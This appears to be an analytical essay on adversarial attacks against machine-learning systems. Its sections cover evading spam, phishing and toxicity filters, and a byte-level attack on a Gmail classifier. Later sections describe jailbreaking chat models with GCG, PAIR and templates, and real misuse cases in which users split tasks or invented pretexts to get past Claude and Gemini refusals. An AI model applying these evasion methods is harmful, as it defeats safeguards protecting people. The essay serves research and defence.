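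Pixel perturbations and word substitutions target only the fourth layer, the content model. If each layer independently stopped 70% of spam, all four together would let through 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. An attacker whose adversarial examples always fooled the content model would still get only 0.3³, or 2.7%, of posts through. Facebook's layers share information, so they aren't independent. For example, an account that looks slightly suspicious may get a lower posting limit.

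The system also gives attackers little feedback. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked them. The response may be a ban, a removed post, a test to prove the user is human, or nothing for a while, and the same post can get different responses at different times. Square Attack and TextFooler both need a score after every query, so neither would work here without major changes.

More layers don't guarantee safety, though. The phishing detector also had several parts, and a blurred logo could still confuse it.

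### How much access attackers have

One company's system may not be typical. Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2024). They asked each person about one project and what an outsider could see of it or send to it.

White-box evasion was possible for 4.1% of the respondents' projects and black-box evasion for 34.6%. The researchers also compared the number of queries that outsiders could send with the number that 11 published black-box attacks needed:

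| Queries | Projects that allow this many | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 0 |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, but few projects set their limit in that range. Projects tend to allow either very few queries or a very large number. TextFooler needs an average of 1,134 queries for a film review, which at most 24% of the projects would allow if the limit applies to each attacker as a whole.

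These percentages cover all kinds of AI projects, including internal tools that nobody outside the company would want to attack. Spam filters and content detectors have to accept input from strangers, so their figures are probably higher. The respondents were volunteers, many recruited through social media or professional groups, and they reported on their own systems. The survey is still useful for choosing a threat model. White-box access is rare, so an evaluator who assumes it for a security claim should explain how the attacker would get it.

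### Counting queries and counting days

Researchers often judge an attack by how many queries it needs, but a 2021 contest shows how misleading this can be. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter the pages' code so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors. The detectors returned a phishing probability for each submission, and a page passed if this was below 0.1. If teams tied on the number of successes, the team that had used fewer queries won.

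Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the teams in first and third place relied only on their expertise in web pages and phishing. The fourth team probably used an automated search.

The winners' attack used the fewest queries. But the two winners, who worked at the security company Kaspersky, finished on day 42, the last day of the contest, while the third-place contestant, who worked alone, finished on day 12. That makes 84 person-days for the winners and 12 for third place, although the winners spent part of that time waiting to see how others did. The fourth team's attack used 9,982 queries but may have taken the least human effort.

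The scoring also discouraged computed attacks. The winners had planned to train a copy of the detectors, which takes many queries, but dropped the plan when they saw that the leading team had used only a few hundred. The contest therefore shows that experts can beat these detectors by hand, but they might have chosen computed attacks if the number of queries had not affected their score.

Automated attacks can also need few queries. *Raze to the Ground* (Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that chooses among possible changes to a page's code, using only the detector's output. It defeated leading research detectors with 30 queries. The contest winners averaged 32 per page, though against different detectors. Designing the list of changes takes expertise, but people without that expertise can run the finished program.

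Research papers rarely count this sort of effort. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none included people's time. The papers' subjects also differed from what attackers usually target, with 63% using image data and only 5% dealing with malware, phishing or network intrusions.

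### Whether people fall for the altered page

A phishing page has to fool a person as well as a detector. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can spot phishing pages, using 470 participants in two groups of 235. Each participant saw screenshots of 15 pages that belonged to or imitated 15 well-known brands, and judged whether each page was legitimate.

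Everyone saw seven legitimate pages. The first group also saw eight ordinary phishing pages. The second group instead saw four phishing pages that the researchers had altered to evade their own detector and four of the 100 real pages that Apruzzese and colleagues had collected. The researchers' alterations were a row of small images at the bottom of the page, spelling mistakes, a visible password and a new background image.

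Three of the four alterations fooled people about as often as the unaltered phishing pages did. Spelling mistakes were significantly easier to notice, but people tended to overlook a changed background, even though it is a much larger visual change.

People detected the real phishers' evasive pages more easily than the ordinary phishing pages. Low-effort tricks may therefore lose phishers some victims, which would give them a reason to want subtler ones. But other differences between the two sets might explain the result. The ordinary pages came from a dataset released in 2018, the evasive pages were from 2022, and the sets covered different mixes of brands. The evasive pages might also have been clumsier even without the tricks.

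The researchers told participants the study was about phishing, so people were probably more alert than they would be at home. If so, attackers would fool more people in practice than in the study. None of the altered pages came from a gradient attack, so the study can't show whether computed changes would be harder to notice than handmade ones.

### Misspellings that people write

Someone who wants to get an abusive comment past a filter can misspell the word that would trigger it. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected over 600,000 altered spellings from more than 18 million sentences, mostly from online comments. Their method, ANTHRO, groups words that sound alike and differ by only a few characters, such as "dirty" and "dirrrty".

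The 600,000 spellings in the collection show how people alter words, but not all of them are attempts at evasion. People also stretch words for emphasis, make puns such as "democRATs", or mistype.

Le and colleagues checked whether the misspellings that attack programs produce look like the ones people write. They generated altered versions of offensive words with ANTHRO and three older programs, then counted how many appeared in real comments.

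| Program | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 82.4% | 55.7% |
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| VIPER | 3.2% | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.27% |

ANTHRO has an obvious advantage because it takes its spellings from people. The Reddit figures cover spellings of only five words, and a spelling counted only if at least 50 people had used it. The news figures come from over 3,000 words and 34 million comments, so they are better evidence that the older programs mostly produce spellings that people don't use.

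The difference matters when a filter corrects the text first. Le and colleagues attacked BERT and a related model on three datasets of abusive comments. Without correction, ANTHRO succeeded on 80% of texts on average, TextBugger on 81% and DeepWordBug on 51%. Converting accented letters and look-alike characters back to ordinary ones cut DeepWordBug's success rate to at most 6% on any dataset. With a spelling corrector as well, TextBugger succeeded 66% of the time and ANTHRO 74%.

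People who compared the texts also thought ANTHRO preserved the meaning better than TextBugger and looked more like human writing. Word substitution preserves meaning less reliably because it removes the original word. A reader can still recognize a misspelt insult, but a synonym may be milder. Chen and colleagues got a similar result when they compared ordinary users' tricks with TextFooler.

ANTHRO's success rates still overestimate what ordinary commenters achieve. The attack tries many human spellings on the model and keeps the one that works best, which few commenters would do. Ye, Le and Lee (2023) came closer to ordinary use in *NoisyHate*. They took toxic comments, found the word that mattered most to a BERT classifier, and replaced it with a human misspelling chosen without testing it on the filter. Crowdworkers then removed unconvincing results, leaving 1,339 sentences.

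Google's Perspective flagged 81.4% of the original comments as toxic, but only 67.2% after one word in each was misspelt. The attack made no queries to Perspective. BERT did worse, detecting 55.7% of the altered comments.

Ye and colleagues also retried four published examples from 2017 to 2019 that had fooled Perspective. Doubling a letter in "idiot" had lowered one comment's toxicity score from 0.84 to 0.20. By 2022 the same altered comment scored 0.88, and all four examples scored above 0.5. These results show that an attack can stop working after an update, though four examples are too few to show how much the filter had improved overall. A person can invent another spelling in seconds, but an attacker who relies on a program may have to change the program.

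Spelling correction helps but is not enough. The best of four correctors restored 75.5% of the altered words overall but only 32.2% of those containing special characters. A much simpler corrector restored 80.9% of that group.

### A published model inside Gmail

The best evidence that a computed attack can work on a real system comes from a test done with Google's permission. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied a classifier that Gmail uses to identify each attachment's file type and send it to the right malware scanner. Changing 13 bytes misled the classifier in 90% of cases, and the files remained valid.

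The attack worked this well partly because Google had published the classifier with the same parameters that Gmail used, so an attacker could compute gradients on the exact production model. When the researchers assumed the attacker had only a separately trained copy, changing 10 bytes worked 35% of the time, compared with 90% on the exact model.

Google then deployed a new version that the researchers had helped design. Against this version, a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. Some of the fall from 90% to 20% reflects reduced access rather than improved robustness, because only the 90% figure assumes white-box access. Nasr and colleagues accept that an attacker with the new parameters, or with a very large number of queries, could still succeed.

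These success rates are also against only one classifier, and Gmail has other checks. The researchers got a test file through the whole system, but sent it only to their own account. By the standard used for the MITRE ATLAS cases, this was not a malicious incident. It does show that the same setting can offer both a motive and a workable computed attack, which the stop-sign example did not show.

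### Cloaking photographs and artwork

Some people use pixel perturbations outside research, although most of them wouldn't think of themselves as attackers. Fawkes, a free program that University of Chicago researchers released in 2020, slightly alters people's photographs before they post them. The changes are meant to stop a face-recognition system trained on those photographs from recognizing the person later. Glaze, from the same laboratory, does something similar for artists, so that an image generator trained on their pictures learns the wrong style.

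Both programs interfere with training, so they are closer to poisoning than to the attacks in earlier sections. But they compute the changes in much the same way, using gradients on a substitute model, and rely on the changes transferring to someone else's model. The user only has to press a button, so an attack packaged this well requires no expertise to use.

The protection these tools offer is doubtful. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues point out that a user can't change a photograph once a company has copied it, while the company can wait for a better model. They found that newer models, and models trained to resist the cloaks, could still recognize people. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues similarly found that simple, widely available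 image processing was enough to make style copying work again on images protected by Glaze and two other tools.

Artists who cloak their images have to add the perturbation first, and it must then hold against every model that anyone trains later. Attackers usually act after the defender, so malware, for example, only needs to get past the current detector. Failures of cloaking are therefore weak evidence about attacks that only have to work once.

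### When a computed attack is the cheapest option

Attackers who want money usually choose the method that takes the least effort. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in a 2022 discussion quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues that the optimization takes fewer resources than building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving a recognizable mark on them.

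Suppose a phisher spends $10 worth of time altering each page by hand, and half of the pages get past the detector, so each success costs $20. A program that alters the pages costs $2,000 to build and $1 per page to run, and 90% of its pages get through, so each success costs $1.11 after the initial expense. The program becomes cheaper after about 106 successful pages. If the detector is updated after only 50 successes, the phisher would have done better to work by hand. And if one blurred logo works on every copy of a page, altering by hand costs almost nothing per copy, and the program never pays for itself.

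This calculation depends heavily on the attacker's access to the model. If the exact model is public, as in the Google case, an attacker can test as much as they like without alerting anyone. A close copy of the model, or a system that accepts unlimited queries and returns scores, also makes the search cheap. Against a system like Facebook's, an attacker may spend more on new accounts than on computation.

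For a computed attack to be worthwhile, simple tricks also have to fail, or cause too many problems when they succeed. A computed attack is more attractive if the filter already corrects common misspellings, or if a blurred logo makes customers suspicious. It is also more attractive when a failed attempt would be a serious setback, for example by exposing new malware that took months to write. Failure matters less to a spammer who can send another million messages.

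The attacker must also get the altered input to the model intact, which is easier with a file attachment than with a photograph that a website compresses. Finally, fooling the model must achieve the attacker's goal, or at least remove the hardest obstacle to it. Gmail's file-type classifier nearly met this condition, because a misclassification could send a malicious file to a scanner that wasn't designed to recognize it.

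An evaluator can estimate most of these requirements for a particular system by giving two testers the same number of hours, one using the attack software and the other working by hand. The comparison should include the time spent setting up the software, the accounts and queries each tester used, and how many of their successful attacks still worked after the system's next update.

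## What token attacks show about misuse of chat models

Researchers usually count a token attack on a chat model as a success when the model stops refusing a harmful request. Before anyone comes to harm, four things have to happen:

1. The model opens its answer by agreeing to the request.
2. It goes on to do what the request asked.
3. The content is correct and detailed enough to use.
4. The content helps someone who couldn't easily have got the same help elsewhere.

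GCG directly optimizes only for an agreeable opening to the model's reply. Its loss is the same whether the next sentence begins a working method, a vague essay or a refusal. Scoring attacks by the absence of refusal phrases checks little more than whether the reply opens agreeably.

Correctness is harder to check. Rando and colleagues point out that people without expert knowledge struggle to judge whether instructions for building a bomb would work. A correct answer may also be useless to the attacker. In their extreme example, a prompt asks the model to repeat a harmful text. The model may comply fully and accurately, but the attacker already had the text.

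Evaluators have no settled way to measure whether a model's answer adds to what a person could already do without it. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) call the frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, especially for systems whose abilities depend on context, prompting and connected tools.

These invented figures show how much the choice of measure can matter:

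| Outcome | Number | Share of all attempts | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 100% | – |
| The model doesn't refuse | 80 | 80% | 80% |
| The answer does what the request asked | 56 | 56% | 70% |
| The answer is correct and adds to what the person could easily find | 28 | 28% | 50% |

An evaluator who counts non-refusals would report 80%, almost three times the share of useful answers. The ratio can differ between models, so dividing every such result by three wouldn't correct the error. Suppose a second model refuses more often and answers only 60 attempts, but 54 of those answers comply and 45 are useful. Counting non-refusals makes it look safer than the first model, even though it gives useful help more often. A more capable model could easily show this pattern, since its answers are more likely to be correct when it complies.

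### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than small image perturbations, which researchers haven't solved after a decade.

Attacks on chat models are hard to define partly because there is no natural limit on what the attacker may do. An image attack needs a budget because the right label depends on the image. A rule that a chat model must never explain how to make explosives applies whatever the input, so any text that gets the explanation counts as an attack, whether it is a role-play, a very long prompt or a string of gibberish. With an open model, the attacker can even retrain it or delete parts of it, because the model only has to produce the harmful information and can get worse at everything else.

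Attacks on chat models are harder to compute than pixel attacks because nobody has a formula for harm that an optimizer could use. Researchers instead optimize for an agreeable opening to the model's reply, but the search through tokens is so inefficient that Rando and colleagues call it close to random search. They say that human experts often find the strongest attacks. This may change now that AI agents can write new ones.

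Evaluations usually use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even when the content is harmless. An attack can also fool the judge. If a defence blocks harmful answers with a filter that resembles the judge, both will miss the same answers, so the defence can get a near-perfect score while letting those answers through.

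Repeated attempts increase the effect of a judge's false alarms. Suppose a judge wrongly calls 3% of harmless answers harmful, and the test allows ten attempts per request and stops at the first success. If the errors are independent, a model that never gives a harmful answer will appear to fail on 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%, of requests. Other researchers may also be unable to repeat results from commercial models, because companies update them without notice.

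Rando and colleagues also answer four objections, including that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy versions to real security. Researchers could still define toy problems for language models, for example by limiting the attacker to a prefix of fixed length, but they have mostly chosen not to. Rando and colleagues do not reject work on the real problem, but they want each paper to state whether it aims to expose a practical danger or to advance scientific understanding. A vague measure of harm can be enough to expose a danger, whereas scientific work needs a narrow problem that researchers can measure properly.

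A second objection is that chat models have an easier task than image classifiers. A classifier must label guacamole as "guacamole" and never give a cat that label, while a chat model never has to explain how to make explosives. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions. Some researchers hope to detect harmful behaviour from a model's internal values, but similar detectors for adversarial images failed once attackers adapted to them.

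Others argue that companies can reduce the risk enough by surrounding the model with filters and keeping the details secret. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but warn that it also stops outsiders from testing the system rigorously. Newer models do seem harder to attack. Rando and colleagues think this may be true of typical attacks, but see hardly any improvement against the worst ones. Resistance to typical attacks still matters for most forms of misuse, because a company that makes 99 of 100 scammers give up has prevented some harm even if the last one succeeds.

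### Counting the attacker's computation

A success rate also doesn't measure how much effort an attack took. If one model complies on the first attempt and another only on the tenth, the success rate is 100% for both in a test that allows ten attempts. *Risk Under Pressure* therefore measured how many arithmetic operations an attack used before it succeeded. It tested ten open models with up to 8 billion parameters on 200 harmful requests and allowed at most ten steps per request.

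The comparison covered three attacks. GCG tried 128 token swaps per step. PAIR used a second language model to rewrite the request after each failure. JailBroken picked at random from eight ready-made templates, such as role-play framings. The table gives the average number of operations, in trillions, used by the time an attack had succeeded on half of the requests. The figure in brackets is the success rate after ten steps.

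| Model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 8 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |
| Tulu 3, trained to imitate good answers | Not reached (31%) | Not reached (42%) | 52 (50%) |
| Tulu 3, after all its training | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Not reached (36%) | 31 (98%) | 21 (86%) |
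| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 189 (67%) | 45 (75%) | 25 (83%) |

Larger models resisted GCG much better but gave little protection against templates. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, the resources needed for an attack rose twentyfold with GCG but less than threefold with JailBroken, which uses templates. More training didn't always help. Tulu 3 resisted all three attacks best after training to imitate good answers, and later training stages made it less resistant.

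Results from the two Qwen3 models show why testing with a token attack can't replace testing with other attacks. Extra safety training cut PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. An evaluator who ran only GCG would conclude that the training had backfired and miss the improvement against PAIR. The researchers attribute the difference to training on harmful requests in natural language, which GCG's strings don't resemble.

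GCG suffixes computed on one model worked on 15% of requests to a larger one, Qwen3-8B, and extra steps soon stopped helping. The paper names two different source models for this test, so anyone repeating it would have to check which is right. The amount of computation an attack needed also varied with its subject. On the model with extra safety training, JailBroken needed about five times as much for harassment as for cybercrime.

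These computation figures are useful for comparing attacks but don't show much about what would deter an attacker. The researchers suggest that defenders could protect a model by making attacks require a lot of computation, as well as by making them fail. But a GCG run on all 200 requests took three to ten hours on one graphics processor, or one to three minutes per request, and the other two attacks took 9 to 18 seconds. Those times wouldn't deter a serious attacker. "Not reached" also means only that ten steps weren't enough, and GCG often runs for 500. A real attacker could also avoid the judge's share of the computation by reading the answers themselves.

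The researchers admit that their measure counts every success equally, regardless of how harmful or useful the answer is. They propose that future work weigh what the attacker gains against the effort the attack takes. Counting operations alongside the success rate gives a better picture of that effort, but doesn't show whether the content was correct or helped anyone.

### Giving the model more time to reason

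Some language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and their developers can let them reason for longer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, tested whether longer reasoning makes a model harder to attack. The study used o1-preview and o1-mini, two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, without training them against the attacks.

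Most of the tests had answers that anyone could check. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In another, the model had to answer a question from a web page in which the attacker had planted instructions to output a single word. In most of these tests, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer.

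The test most similar to GCG let the attacker choose embeddings by gradient descent instead of searching for real tokens. No ordinary user can do this, so the results may give an upper limit on what a token attack could achieve. With enough unrestricted embeddings, the attack nearly always worked. When the attack was weaker, more reasoning helped the model resist it on almost every task.

Longer reasoning gave little protection against harmful requests when the attacker could reword them freely. The attacker, another language model, had up to 25 attempts to obtain information related to each request, and it usually succeeded within a few, however long the target model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the scoring. The attacker often began by removing any sign of bad intent, so the target model answered a harmless-looking question, as OpenAI's rules allowed. The judge then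 compared that answer with the original harmful request and counted the attack as a success.

In a related test, the model refused to explain how to plagiarize academic work without getting caught. When asked how people had done this in the past, it described copying without attribution and rewording other people's text. The judge scored this as help with wrongdoing, but the researchers saw nothing illicit in it. Students are also unlikely to need a chatbot to suggest copying.

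This explanation is plausible, but it comes from the company that wrote the rules. If a harmless rewording gets the same information, either the information wasn't dangerous and the refusal protected nobody, or it was dangerous and the rules have a gap. More reasoning can't help in either case, because the model is already following its rules. Experts in each subject would have to review the answers to determine which is true. Even that might not settle every case, since Zaremba and colleagues found that human evaluators often disagree about whether an answer is harmful.

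The study also included forty human testers, who didn't know how long the model was reasoning. They still succeeded at the highest of five reasoning levels, but needed an average of 22.6 attempts per success, compared with 11.0 at the lowest. The three levels in between hardly differed, at 15.6 to 16.8 attempts.

### What the companies' misuse reports describe

AI companies can see some of the misuse that researchers try to imitate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud and weapons development. The people behind them got around refusals by Claude, Anthropic's model, using ordinary means, and the published cases don't mention optimized token strings.

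Many malicious users divided their work into harmless-looking parts. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian actor who was building tools for phishing and spying. The safeguards were less effective when the actor presented the work as small web-development tasks in separate sessions. A group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons also spread its work over many sessions and hid what the software was for.

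Others invented a pretext or tried again after a refusal. An operator in China told Claude to play a government analyst. In another case, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing dissent, but the user changed the prompt and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets. Google describes a hacker who asked its Gemini model for help with a compromised system and was refused. The hacker then claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, got useful information, and used the same story for several weeks.

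Even a model that resisted every possible GCG suffix would have helped with some misuse, because the requests gave it little reason to refuse. A buyer trying to get round European trade controls asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, all of which are normal business requests. A network of dating apps used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people, but its instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary companion app.

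The closest example to a systematic search came from an AI laboratory that wanted to copy Claude's reasoning to train a rival model. The laboratory automated a trial-and-error search, sending over 12,000 requests that each used a different technique to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, and the laboratory then used the successful techniques on a larger scale.

OpenAI's reports also describe people who add AI to methods they already use. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently based in Cambodia, that used AI to try to make its existing work faster and more accurate. The 2026 report of the same title adds that attackers typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use several companies' models at different stages.

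Access to several models matters when an evaluator assesses what help a person could get elsewhere. One platform in Anthropic's report served virus researchers in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. Its developers set it up to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. A stronger refusal from Claude changed which model those users relied on, and perhaps how good the help was, but didn't stop their work.

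However, the reports have large gaps because they contain only what the companies detected and chose to publish. Anthropic says its cases are notable rather than typical. Its separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse would not include anyone whose attack got past both the model and the company's monitoring. Companies also have good reason not to publish attack strings that work.

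Companies usually can't see what happens to content after it leaves their service. Anthropic had to rely on public sources and other companies' data to learn what happened to propaganda its users had posted. Some business customers have agreements that the company will keep no record of their conversations, and the virus researchers' platform used such a service to hide its content. Companies also can't see what people do with open models on their own computers, where GCG is easiest to run. But a person with an open model can also retrain it to stop refusing, so a token attack may not be the simplest choice even there.

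There are signs of a market for getting past safeguards. Security Affairs' *Google*, a press summary of a February 2026 Google report, mentions underground "jailbreak" services but doesn't explain how they work. If one of them sold optimized strings, its customers would need no expertise. Gibberish suffixes are easy to detect, so companies would probably have noticed if many people were using them on commercial services. The reports don't mention them, which is some evidence that they are rare there, but little evidence about how often people use optimized text that reads naturally.

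### Why evaluators still use token attacks

Token attacks have practical advantages over more realistic tests. Another laboratory with the same model file, code and random seed should get almost the same result. A developer can run the attack overnight on every new version of a model, whereas Zaremba and colleagues needed forty people to collect 100 successful prompts. Human testers also change their methods as they learn, which makes them better attackers but rounds of testing harder to compare.

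A single working string also disproves a developer's claim that no input can make a model produce a certain output, even if no criminal would ever type that string. Failed attacks don't prove such a claim, however. *The Attacker Moves Second* showed that adaptive attacks could break defenses that had withstood earlier attacks.

The cleanest version is an exact-string test, like the one Zou and colleagues used to compare GCG with AutoPrompt, but with harmless target sentences. The evaluator limits the attacker to 20 tokens and a fixed number of operations, and excludes prompts that already contain the target. A computer can then check the output without a judge. Rando and colleagues recommend this kind of narrow, measurable problem for scientific work. The test measures how far an attacker can control a model through its input, and the evaluator can study separately whether the model's harmful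 answers would help anyone.

The result can still matter for misuse, because some people run into safeguards and look for a way round them. Anthropic describes a researcher who spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. The company judged the help "primarily clerical", but says its filters had blocked this work on its stronger models and left the researcher with the weakest ones. A string that reliably got past those filters would have given the researcher a more capable assistant, so Anthropic has good reason to look for such strings before others find them.
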